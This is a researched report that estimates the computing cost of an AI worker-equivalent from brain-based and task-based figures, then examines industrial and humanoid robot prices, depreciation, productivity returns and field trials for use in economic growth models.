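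Physics provides an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to match it, the computer would need at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks the true figure is unlikely to exceed this limit, though he doesn't consider the argument airtight.

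The fourth method uses the amount of data that moves around the brain as evidence of how much computing it does. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and had not checked the estimates it produces.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is below 10 percent.

### Criticisms and later estimates

Carlsmith lists many of the objections himself. One detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The requirement would be higher if the exact timing of spikes matters, or if neurons fire more often than he assumes. It could be lower because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so modeling each one may be unnecessary. It could also be lower because evolution had to build the brain within limits on size and energy and could never redesign it from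 scratch. He finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing.

He also warns that his background is in philosophy, not neuroscience, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures.

A later analysis, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from the same count of mechanisms and adjusts it modestly downward. It also cites views far from Carlsmith's in both directions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects human-level AI to need very little computing, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is orders of magnitude above the analysis's own estimate.

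A brain-based figure is also an estimate of how much computing would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use fewer.

Memory may also be scarcer than FLOP/s. A brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so he regenerated the simulated brain's wiring at every step. An eight-GPU H100 server has 0.64 terabytes of fast memory. Storing those values would therefore take more than 15,000 servers, even though one server could supply the arithmetic for 30 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

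AI companies avoid much of this problem by letting many users share one copy of a model, but memory still limits how many agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) a chip can run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit arithmetic capacity. Agents per FLOP/s therefore rose by nearly 80 percent in a year, an increase that a modeler who tracks only FLOP/s would miss.

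The most important limitation is that hardware doesn't come with the software to do a person's job. Carlsmith stresses that such software may be very hard to create, and creating it also takes computing. Training one image classifier he cites took about a billion times as much computing as using it to classify one image. A growth model with fixed technology can leave training out, since trained software can be copied to every new server. But it then assumes that software able to replace workers already exists, and the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is not evidence that it does.

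### Dollars of computing per worker

In 2020, a $10,000 V100 chip performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so enough chips to match one brain at Carlsmith's central estimate cost about $100,000. *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows $425,000 for a server with 30 petaFLOP/s, including its share of the data center. At that price, the computing capacity to run one brain continuously now costs about $14,000.

Shared among people who each work 2,000 hours a year, the same machine costs about $3,300 per worker-equivalent.

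Both costs are calculated at peak speed, but they should be based on achieved speed, because Carlsmith's estimates are of operations that a computer actually performs. Training runs achieve roughly 40 percent of peak speed. Running finished models for users, which is what an AI worker would mostly do, achieves less. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes 5 to 30 percent.

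| Computing to match a brain | Cost per worker at peak speed | At 40% of peak | At 10% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | $33 | $81 | $330 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | $3,300 | $8,100 | $33,000 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | $330,000 | $810,000 | $3.3 million |

The server's rating of 30 petaFLOP/s also includes the speedup H100 chips get from skipping zeros, a feature that large models seldom use. Without it, the peak is about 16 petaFLOP/s and every cost in the table nearly doubles. Newer GB200 racks cost close to $14,000 per petaFLOP/s without the feature, so the table is more accurate for current equipment than for the H100.

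The brain's computing power is far more uncertain than the price of computing. Carlsmith's main range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, while estimates of the cost per peak petaFLOP/s differ by a factor of about two, even when the H100's peak excludes zero-skipping.

If a worker's output is worth $70,000 a year, it makes little practical difference whether the computing costs $33 or $3,300, because the equipment pays for itself within three weeks either way. At 10^17 FLOP/s and 40 percent of peak speed, however, payback takes almost 12 years, which is longer than anyone has shown AI chips to last in heavy use. Growth modelers therefore most need to know whether the true requirement lies in the upper part of the range.

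### What AI systems use on tasks of known length

In October 2025, Epoch AI instead estimated how many people's work OpenAI's computers could do. It put the company's hardware for running models at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed an estimated 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch also estimated about 20 trillion from ChatGPT's message counts, and settled on a median of 19 trillion.

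Epoch then converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought, OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers.

But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same work. The second conversion uses tests by METR, which measures AI abilities with software tasks that take people a known time. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. This conversion is better for estimating the cost of a worker because it counts finished work, though it covers only software.

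Epoch combined the two to estimate 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the daily computing by 7 million gives 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per worker per eight-hour day, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s while working. That is a twentieth of Carlsmith's central brain-based estimate but still within his range. At the low end of Epoch's interval, 400,000 workers, each would need about 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, just under Carlsmith's central estimate.

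Epoch says its result is about 500 times the number of workers that the brain method would give, but its own figures imply a smaller gap. If each brain-equivalent worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s around the clock, OpenAI's hardware could support about 116,000 of them, and Epoch's result is 60 times that number. If they work only eight hours a day, as Epoch's digital workers do, the gap falls to 20-fold.

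At about $53,000 per GPU, including the data center, the 480,000 chips would cost $25.5 billion. Epoch's 7 million workers work eight hours every day of the year, so they equal about 10 million people working 2,000 hours a year. The hardware costs about $2,500 per worker-equivalent, with a confidence interval of about $60 to $44,000. The brain-based figure would give about $50,000 on the same chips, because the chips run far below their peak speed.

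caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, uses a similar method and estimates that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert labor, on tasks that models already solve. A 2,000-hour worker would need 1,000 GPU-hours a year, or about $6,000 of equipment. This agrees reasonably well with the Epoch calculation, but the two are close relatives, since both convert human working time into tokens.

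OpenAI also used more than half of its computing for training and experiments. Charging all of that to the digital workers would raise the cost of each from $2,500 to about $5,700. A growth model with fixed technology can leave out the cost of training and experiments.

### Costs per task and success rates

In Epoch's example, a software engineer earns $50 to $100 for an hour spent debugging a program. GPT-5 would use $1 to $10 of tokens on the same job, at $10 per million tokens, so it would cost between a fifth and a hundredth as much.

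That comparison applies only when the AI succeeds, and token prices exclude the cost of checking whether it did. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and works half the time, and an engineer paid $75 an hour needs ten minutes to check each result. Every attempt then costs $17.50, and every success costs $35. The AI is still cheaper than the $75 engineer, but by a factor of about two instead of 15, and most of the remaining cost is human time, which better hardware would hardly reduce.

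Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. On OSWorld, a test in which AI agents operate ordinary computer programs, the best agent completed 72.7 percent of tasks and people completed 72.4 percent, according to 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026). Agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. But test tasks are short and have clear answers. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the leading Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

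The same problem affects forecasts of the total AI workforce. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimate that chips built from 2025 through 2027, running the most capable models, could supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could supply the hours of 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The AI totals count hours without adjusting for the quality of the work.

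Cost is also better measured per completed task than per hour an agent runs. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Spread over a fifth of the 140 to 700 million workers, that is $19,000 to $190,000 for one full-time worker's hours, about the range of human salaries. An hour of a top agent's work can therefore cost as much as an hour of a person's. The agent is cheaper only because it may finish several hours of human work in that time.

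### A server worth $9 million that rents for $140,000

At Carlsmith's central estimate and peak speed, one eight-GPU server replaces 130 workers. If each worker produces $70,000 of work a year, the server produces $9.1 million. At that rate it would earn back its $425,000 cost in 17 days, although *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives about a week. Yet the same post gives the server's rental price as about $140,000 a year, a 65th of the assumed value of its work.

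Part of the gap arises because the server runs below its peak speed in practice. At 40 percent of peak, it replaces 52 workers and the gap falls to 26-fold. Also leaving out the zero-skipping feature reduces the gap to about 14-fold.

A worker may also need more computing than Carlsmith's central estimate. The rent would equal the value of the work at peak speed if the requirement were 65 times higher, or about 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is within his range, so we can't rule out a requirement that high from the rent alone.

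The task-based figures make this explanation less likely. Epoch's estimate implies about 170 worker-equivalents per eight-GPU server, even at the low speeds at which OpenAI's chips actually run. If each is valued at $70,000 a year, the server would produce $12 million a year, so the gap is even larger than with the brain-based figure. For the tasks AI can do, it seems to need far less than 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

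Competition among sellers lowers the price of AI work, but when chips are scarce, competition among buyers should raise it. By caseymilkweed's estimate, all the AI chips installed at the end of 2024 could have done 8 million hours of human work per hour, in a world with roughly a billion knowledge workers. If a server could replace 130 employees, companies would have bid its rent up toward the millions of dollars it saved them.

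Most of the gap probably comes from work that AI can't yet do reliably. An employee's salary pays for a whole job, including noticing what needs doing and correcting mistakes, while a server's rent reflects the parts of jobs that customers currently trust to AI. Many of OpenAI's tokens also go to casual questions that nobody would pay a professional to answer.

If this is right, the rent is weak evidence of how much computing a capable AI worker would need. A growth modeler who uses the $9 million figure assumes both full automation and that wages stay at $70,000 while servers replace hundreds of millions of people.

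### Computing needs that fall every year

The computing that a task needs falls over time as developers find ways to get the same performance from smaller models and fewer operations. In a growth model, this algorithmic progress lowers the computing per worker-equivalent, so the same chips can do the work of more people.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a computing cost of $3,300 per worker would fall to $550 after one year and about $90 after two. But the estimate relates models' abilities to the computing used to train them, and the computing needed to run them may fall at a different rate.

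Prices give more direct evidence on running costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

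The price of a given level of performance drops 66 percent a quarter when that level is new and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early decline comes from shrinking profit rather than savings in computing.

Cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of the 13-fold fall. In Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of computing falls by about 35 percent a year, or 1.5-fold. That leaves a factor of eight or nine for better algorithms, smaller models and lower margins combined, which is compatible with Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate.

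A modeler who already includes falling hardware prices should therefore not reduce the computing per worker by the full 13-fold, since that would count cheaper chips twice. All these rates also apply to a fixed level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the best available AI worker can remain expensive even as the cost of last year's best falls close to zero.

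Applying these rates to Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is harder to justify, because the figure estimates how much computing should be enough with suitable software, not how much any existing program needs. The first AI able to replace workers might need much more, and later versions could then improve on it quickly, or it might need less from the start.

### Physical work

*The AI Industrial Explosion* assigns the same 0.23 petaFLOP/s to every worker, whether the job is accounting or welding, while *GATE* lets computing requirements differ substantially between tasks. If office and physical workers each need $3,300 of computing, the computing costs less than a physical worker's share of a $30,000 robot body, which is about $7,500. If physical work instead needed 100 times as much computing as office work, a figure chosen only for illustration, the computing for each physical worker would cost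 $330,000.

Brain-based estimates give little support to such a large difference, because the same brain does both kinds of work and Carlsmith's range covers the whole brain. Task-based estimates can't show whether the difference is real, because they come from software and other desk work, where a model can spend longer on each token. A robot has to process video and adjust its movements many times a second, so slow responses are a problem, for example when it is holding something heavy.

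## Statistics on industrial robot prices, service lives and productivity

Factories have used industrial robots since the 1960s. An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves along at least three axes and can switch between jobs such as welding, painting and stacking boxes. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, collects figures from nearly all suppliers. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, which raised the number in use by 9 percent to 5 million.

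### What an installed robot costs

IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values yearly installations at a record $16.7 billion. Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025) reports that 542,000 robots were installed in 2024. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an average price of about $30,800. This average covers both small arms that pick up circuit boards and large ones that lift car doors. *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies* (Cette, Spiezia and Nobile) reports average prices between $30,000 and $100,000 for the United States, Germany, Britain and Japan from 1998 to 2021.

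To do useful work, a robot arm needs a gripper or welding torch, a fixture to hold the parts, a fence or sensors to protect people, and a program for its particular job. Engineers call the complete installation a cell. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) cites IFR's estimate that the arm makes up only about a third of the cost of the whole system.

The table applies this ratio to a handling cell with an average arm and to a welding cell with a larger arm. It assumes that the larger arm costs $60,000 and that a robot works at the same pace as a person.

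| | Handling cell | Welding cell |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | $30,800 | $60,000 |
| Tools, safety equipment, programming and installation | $61,600 | $120,000 |
| Total | $92,400 | $180,000 |
| Per worker-equivalent, one shift (2,000 hours a year) | $92,400 | $180,000 |
| Per worker-equivalent, two shifts (4,000 hours) | $46,200 | $90,000 |
| Per worker-equivalent, nonstop (8,760 hours) | $21,100 | $41,100 |

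The one-third ratio is a rough average for the industry. A factory that installs 50 identical cells can write the program once, so it spends less on engineering per cell than a workshop that installs only one. Part of the cost is human labor, and that part would fall if machines could program and install other machines. A humanoid robot might also avoid some of the cost by using tools and workplaces built for people.

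A growth model should use the price of the whole robot cell, since the arm produces nothing without the rest of the cell. Using the price of the arm alone would overstate output per dollar of capital by a factor of three.

### Robot prices since 1990

Between 1990 and 2005, robot prices in six rich countries fell by 40 to 60 percent in dollars, depending on the country. Changes in exchange rates caused a substantial part of that fall. IFR calculated that quality-adjusted prices in 2005 were less than a quarter of their 1990 level, a fall of at least about 9 percent a year.

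Jurkat and colleagues describe how IFR made the adjustment. Five manufacturers supplied list prices and technical details for two models each. IFR then estimated what a robot with 2005 features would have cost in each earlier year. It used US computer prices for the control unit, weighted at 20 percent. For the moving parts, weighted at 40 percent, it assumed that cost rises in proportion to improvements in payload, accuracy, speed and reach. The remaining 40 percent covered parts that don't change, such as the casing.

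Suppose the 2005 model is twice as fast as the 1990 model and otherwise the same. Speed counts for 30 percent of the improvement in the moving parts, so IFR's method would add 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percent, to the 1990 price. In 1990, a buyer who needed that speed might have had to buy two robots. The method therefore measures an assumed cost of making better robots, which may differ a lot from the value of the extra work they do.

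Estimates for single countries conflict. Cette and colleagues estimate that quality-adjusted robot prices fell by 11.1 percent a year in the United States and 28.6 percent a year in Japan from 1990 to 2005. The Japanese figure is hard to believe, because it would leave the 2005 price below 1 percent of the 1990 price.

IFR stopped producing its price indices after 2005 because of the effort involved and its confidentiality rules. Later evidence comes mainly from Japan. *Measuring Robot Quality*, by Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, compared price indices with and without quality adjustment from 1990 to 2018. According to their VoxEU column, quality per robot improved about 3 percentage points a year more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Price trends differ between types of robot. *Robots and Employment*, another study of Japan, found that welding robots became substantially cheaper.

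Average robot prices have also fallen because factories now buy more small robots. Counting this part of the fall as technical progress would overstate that progress. Even the fall of 9 to 11 percent a year in robot prices before 2005 was far slower than the 33 percent a year for personal computers over a similar period, so a growth model needs separate price trends for robots and computing.

### How long robots last

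IFR estimates the number of robots in use by adding up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that every robot works for exactly 12 years. The exception is Japan, where the national robot association reports the number. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, says a pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested an average service life closer to 15 years. For tax purposes, owners in Germany and the United States write robots off over five or six years, but Müller thinks this is shorter than the robots' real service life, partly because owners can refurbish them. He expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five years.

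Jurkat and colleagues calculated that IFR's figures imply a depreciation rate of 4 to 7 percent a year. This rate follows from the 12-year rule and the growth of the market, so it isn't independent evidence of durability. In 2025, for example, factories installed about 600,000 robots and the stock rose by about 410,000. IFR therefore removed about 190,000 robots from its count, or 4 percent of the stock. Most of these were bought around 2013, when the market was much smaller.

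Cette and colleagues consider depreciation rates of 4 to 7 percent very low and use 10 percent, the usual rate for equipment. The next table shows how much the choice of rate matters. The assumed installations grow by 7.5 percent a year to 600,000 in 2025, which reproduces IFR's total of 5 million under the 12-year rule.

| Assumption | Estimated robots in use, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every robot lasts 5 years | 2.6 million |
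| Every robot lasts 12 years (IFR) | 5.0 million |
| Every robot lasts 15 years | 5.7 million |
| 5% of the stock is lost each year | 5.2 million |
| 10% of the stock is lost each year | 3.7 million |
| 20% of the stock is lost each year | 2.3 million |

A constant 10 percent depreciation rate starts removing robots from the estimated stock in their first year, while IFR's rule removes none until their twelfth. IFR's rule probably measures working capacity more accurately, because owners repair robots they still have work for. The gap between the two estimates widens in a boom because, as in Whelan's lightbulb example, few robots are then old enough to wear out.

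The arm may also outlast the rest of its cell. A car plant may scrap grippers and fixtures when it changes models, even though the arms have years of work left. Since the arm is only a third of the cell's cost, its service life could be a poor guide to how long the whole investment lasts.

### Why heavier use can raise depreciation

IFR counts robots but doesn't track the hours they run, so its 12-year service life applies to the hours factories have typically run them. A growth model that assumes robots run nonstop needs an estimate of how much faster they would wear out.

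Klarl (2022), in *Fragile Robots, Economic Growth and Convergence*, built a growth model in which depreciation depends on use. He points out that friction in the joints causes more than half of the faults in heavy industrial robots. His formula is:

depreciation rate = β^φ ÷ φ

Here β is the share of capacity in use and φ measures how steeply wear rises with use. If φ is 1.7, his central value, doubling the use of a machine multiplies its yearly wear by 2^1.7, or about 3.2. Because φ is greater than 1, each extra hour causes more wear than the one before. Owners stop adding hours when the extra output is no longer worth the extra wear, so some capacity stays idle even when there is work for it.

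The following table applies this idea to a robot cell whose owners reinvest everything. The cell nets 30 cents a year per dollar of capital on two shifts and loses 8 percent a year to wear, about what a 12-year life implies. Running it nonstop roughly doubles its hours and output.

| Use | φ | Net output per dollar | Yearly wear | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shifts | – | $0.30 | 8% | 3.2 years |
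| Nonstop | 1 (wear proportional to hours) | $0.60 | 16% | 1.6 years |
| Nonstop | 1.4 | $0.60 | 21% | 1.8 years |
| Nonstop | 1.7 | $0.60 | 26% | 2.0 years |
| Nonstop | 2 | $0.60 | 32% | 2.5 years |

Running nonstop speeds up growth in every case, but at the highest value of φ, wear cancels more than half of the gain.

Klarl took his range for φ from studies of ordinary machinery, including US and Danish estimates between 1.44 and 1.7, and knows of no estimate for robots. The value for robots may be closer to 1. A robot's joint wears about as much per turn at night as by day, unless nonstop running leaves no time for maintenance or overheats the motors.

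In Klarl's simulations, models that assume full use overstate the growth rate by 51 to 98 percent. This range is best read as an illustration, because his formula sets wear at full use to 1 ÷ φ. At his central value of φ, that is 59 percent a year, far above what a 12-year service life suggests.

### What robots did for productivity

The best-known estimate of robots' effect on productivity comes from *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), which covers industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It compares the change in each industry's robots per hour worked with the change in its output per hour, and estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to yearly labor productivity growth. Over 14 years, that raises output per hour by about 5 percent. *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon, 2019) cites a figure of 0.37, from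 an earlier version of the paper.

A simple comparison could mislead, because industries that are growing for other reasons may buy more robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore looked for something that made robots attractive to an industry but predated their spread. They listed the jobs that robots do, such as welding and assembling, and marked every US occupation whose title contained one of them. They then calculated the share of each industry's working hours in 1980 that came from those occupations (Graetz 2015, slides). Industries with a high share had more reason to buy robots later, and Graetz and Michaels used only the variation in robot use that this share predicted.

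The method works only if such industries had no other reason to become more productive. That is doubtful, because welding and assembly are done mostly in factories, which were also adopting other machinery and moving production abroad. Cette and colleagues cite two later studies that reduce the estimate. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024) left out services and other industries with almost no robots, which cut the effect roughly in half. Almeida and Sequeira (2024) extended the data to 2017 and found that the effect more than halved from the first decade to the second.

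Newer studies use data on individual firms. In France, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that firms adopting robots between 2010 and 2015 increased their output, productivity and employment, while workers' share of income fell. In the Netherlands, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen found higher output and more hours worked at adopting firms from 2009 to 2020, but losses at their competitors.

Firms that buy robots differ from firms that don't. They may be larger, better managed or already expecting to grow, so they might have pulled ahead without robots. The Dutch results also reveal a problem with comparing adopters to their rivals. If an adopter takes customers from its rivals, the comparison counts their loss as part of the gain from robots. Firm studies are good evidence that robots are profitable for the firms that choose them, but they don't show how much output robots add to the whole economy.

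### The return on a dollar of robots

Growth models need output per dollar of capital, which these studies don't report directly. In the figures that Cette and colleagues take from Graetz and Michaels, one more robot per million hours worked is associated with 14.4 percent more output per hour in industries that use robots. A million hours is a year's work for 500 people. If each produces $40 an hour, their annual output is $40 million, and 14.4 percent of that is nearly $6 million. One robot would then add as much output as 72 people, or about $60 a year for every dollar spent on a $92,400 cell.

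An ordinary robot arm doesn't do that much work, so industries that bought robots must have improved in other ways at the same time. Jurkat and colleagues recommend treating IFR's robot counts as a proxy for automation in general, and the productivity estimates probably also include the effects of conveyors, computer-controlled machine tools and reorganized factories.

A second estimate of what robots earn comes from Cette and colleagues, who calculated robots' share of GDP in two ways. The first multiplies the value of the robots by their user cost, which for the United States in 2021 was around 15 percent of the purchase price a year. The second works backward from the productivity estimates and gives a share six to nine times as large. If the robots' value is right, this larger share implies that each dollar of robot arms earns about $0.90 to $1.35 a year, or $0.30 to $0.45 per dollar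 of the whole cell.

This result is fragile. The two methods also differ by a factor of nearly 40 in how much they estimate added robot capital alone has contributed to growth in the United States and Germany since 2005. That would raise the yearly return to almost $2 for each dollar spent on the robot cell.

To break even, an owner who pays 9.5 percent interest, loses 8 percent a year to wear and sees robot prices fall by 3 percent a year must earn about 20 cents a year per dollar of the robot's value.

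| Basis | Yearly return per dollar of installed cell |
|---|---|
| Break-even for the owner | $0.20 |
| Robots' share of GDP | $0.30–0.45 |
| Robots' share of GDP, with the productivity effect halved | $0.15–0.23 |
| Contributions to growth | almost $2 |
| Productivity estimate applied directly | about $60 |

The lowest three rows are consistent with how many robots firms buy. If robots returned $2 a year on each dollar, they would pay for themselves in six months, and companies would be buying far more than 600,000 a year. The most plausible return for today's industrial robots is therefore 20 to 45 cents a year per dollar, close to the 20 to 40 cents estimated from AI computing rents. If all returns were reinvested and robots wore out at 8 percent a year, the stock of robots would double in about two to six years.

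### Narrow tasks chosen because they pay

Transport equipment makers had about 45 percent of the world's industrial robots in 2021, and electronics and electrical equipment makers had another 30 percent, according to Cette and colleagues. Robots are similarly concentrated in a few industries in China, which installed 59 percent of all new robots in 2025. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics, cars, and metal and machinery took 72 percent of China's new robots.

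These industries make large numbers of identical products, so they can run one program for years and spread the cost of integration over millions of parts. Even so, robots do a small share of the work. Germany had the most robots per hour worked of the 29 countries that Cette and colleagues studied, at 4.1 per million hours, or about one for every 120 full-time workers.

Companies automate the most profitable tasks first, so the average return on existing robots is probably higher than the return on the next task to be automated. Almeida and Sequeira found a shrinking effect, which would fit this. Applying a 30-cent return to plumbing or elder care assumes that a robot can do the work, and that setting it up for each new home costs no more than setting it up for one station on an assembly line.

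The bias could also be in the other direction, with current figures overstating the cost of more adaptable robots. Two-thirds of a robot cell's cost comes from arranging a workplace around a machine that has little ability to adapt. A robot that could learn a new job by watching someone do it would need much less of that spending, and could move to other work when demand changed.

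## Trials and cost projections for general-purpose robots

Developers hope that general-purpose robots will avoid most of an industrial arm's setup costs. Many of these robots are humanoids, with two arms and usually two legs. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work.

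### Prices, targets and production costs

The table converts Chinese prices at 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

| Robot | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 AIR (compact) | $4,300 | List price, June 2026 |
| Unitree R1 (compact) | $5,800 | List price, June 2026 |
| Unitree G1 (child-sized) | $13,500 | List price, 2026 |
| 1X Neo | $20,000, or $500 a month | List price, 2026 |
| Unitree H1 (full-size) | $86,000 | Average sale price, 2023 |
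| Figure 03 | $130,000 | Price given in a 2026 review |
| Tesla Optimus (full-size) | $20,000 | Reported target |

The prices of the G1, Neo and Figure 03 come from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI. Binder reports Tesla's target for a future product, so that figure shouldn't count as evidence of what a full-size robot costs today. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) describes the R1's lowest price as a cut from 39,900 yuan to 29,900. But *宇树R1人形机器人开放现货销售，起售价2.99万元* (王, 2026) lists two models, and the standard R1 still costs 39,900 yuan.

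Sale prices can be far above production costs. According to Cheng's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*, Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of 167,600 yuan ($24,300) in the first nine months of 2025, at a gross margin of 62.9 percent. Each robot therefore cost about $9,000 to make, before research and overheads. Cheng attributes the high margin partly to Unitree making its own motors, gearboxes and sensors.

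Prices of individual parts give a rough idea of how that cost breaks down. Unitree sells a seven-jointed arm from 9,900 yuan ($1,400), according to TechNode's *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900* (2026). If Unitree makes the same 60 percent margin on the arm as on its components overall, the arm costs about $570 to produce, and a pair would account for roughly an eighth of the cost of an average robot.

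Complex hands could make humanoids much more expensive. A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot. Tesla's $20,000 target is therefore more ambitious than it seems from the G1's price.

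List prices also leave out installation costs. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* notes that existing international safety guidelines focus on robot arms, so there are still no rules for humanoids working unfenced among people. A humanoid that needs a fence and special fixtures would incur some of the installation costs it was supposed to avoid.

### What robots have done at work

The best-documented factory trial was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Figure 02 humanoid placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. BMW Group, the customer, reports that the robot worked ten-hour weekday shifts, ran for about 1,250 hours (about six months of shifts) and moved more than 90,000 parts.

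Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* adds that the robot had to handle three parts per cycle, in no more than 84 seconds. It therefore completed about 30,000 cycles, an average of one every 150 seconds of running time. It may have spent much of that time waiting for the line, so its working speed is unknown.

Figure wanted its robot to place all three parts correctly in over 99 percent of cycles and to need no human interventions. Assembly Magazine points out that the company published no data on whether the robot met these targets. But humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* presents the accuracy target as a result the robot achieved.

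Figure's earlier claims about the same project also went beyond what its customer confirmed. In February 2025, its chief executive wrote that a fleet of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at a time, that it was practicing outside production hours, and that it did a single task.

Most other figures come from the robots' makers.

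| Robot and task | Length of run | Speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure humanoid, sorting parcels | 1 hour | About 25% of a person's | 95% |
| DYNA robot, folding napkins | 24 hours | About 60% of a person's | 99.4%, no interventions |
| Xiaomi humanoids, installing nuts | 3 hours | 76 seconds a cycle | 90.2% |
| AGIBOT G2, electronics line | 140 hours | Not given | 99.9% |
| PIABOT G2, electronics plant | 8 hours | 12.6 seconds a task | No errors in 2,283 tasks |
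| Aitu prototype, handling fabric | Not given | 20–30% of a person's | 97% |

Rivière and Denain estimated the speed of Figure's parcel sorting themselves from an uncut video, which makes the estimate more credible than one from the robot's maker. The figure of 60 percent of human speed for DYNA's robot looks doubtful. The robot folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 100 seconds, so a person would have to take a minute per napkin for that figure to be right.

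A robot can work faster than a person at a narrow task. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a PIABOT G2 tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker. At that speed the robot would produce 40 percent more per hour, but this compares its best time with the worker's usual one.

The same article gives Aitu's estimate that its sewing-factory robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. But Aitu's chief executive told 潮新闻 (*人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？*, 2026) that the robot works at only 20 to 30 percent of human efficiency. At 25 percent, a robot running around the clock would do the work of about one person. To pay for itself in 18 months, it could cost no more than 18 months of that person's wages, or about four and a half months of wages if it ran for a single shift.

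Robots with similar success rates can need very different amounts of supervision. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* reports that Xiaomi's robots, working in the company's own car factory, had a 90.2 percent success rate on a 76-second cycle, which means a failure about every 13 minutes. If a person needs two minutes to fix each failure, every robot takes up 15 percent of a worker's time. At the 99.9 percent success rate that IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports for AGIBOT, a robot with the same cycle time would fail about once every 21 hours.

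Agility Robotics' Digit robots have operated for longer than the robots in these short runs, with over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to company figures cited by humanoid.guide. They moved more than 100,000 containers at the logistics company GXO, but New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Deployment Tracker (2026)* finds little public detail on how often people had to intervene or help remotely.

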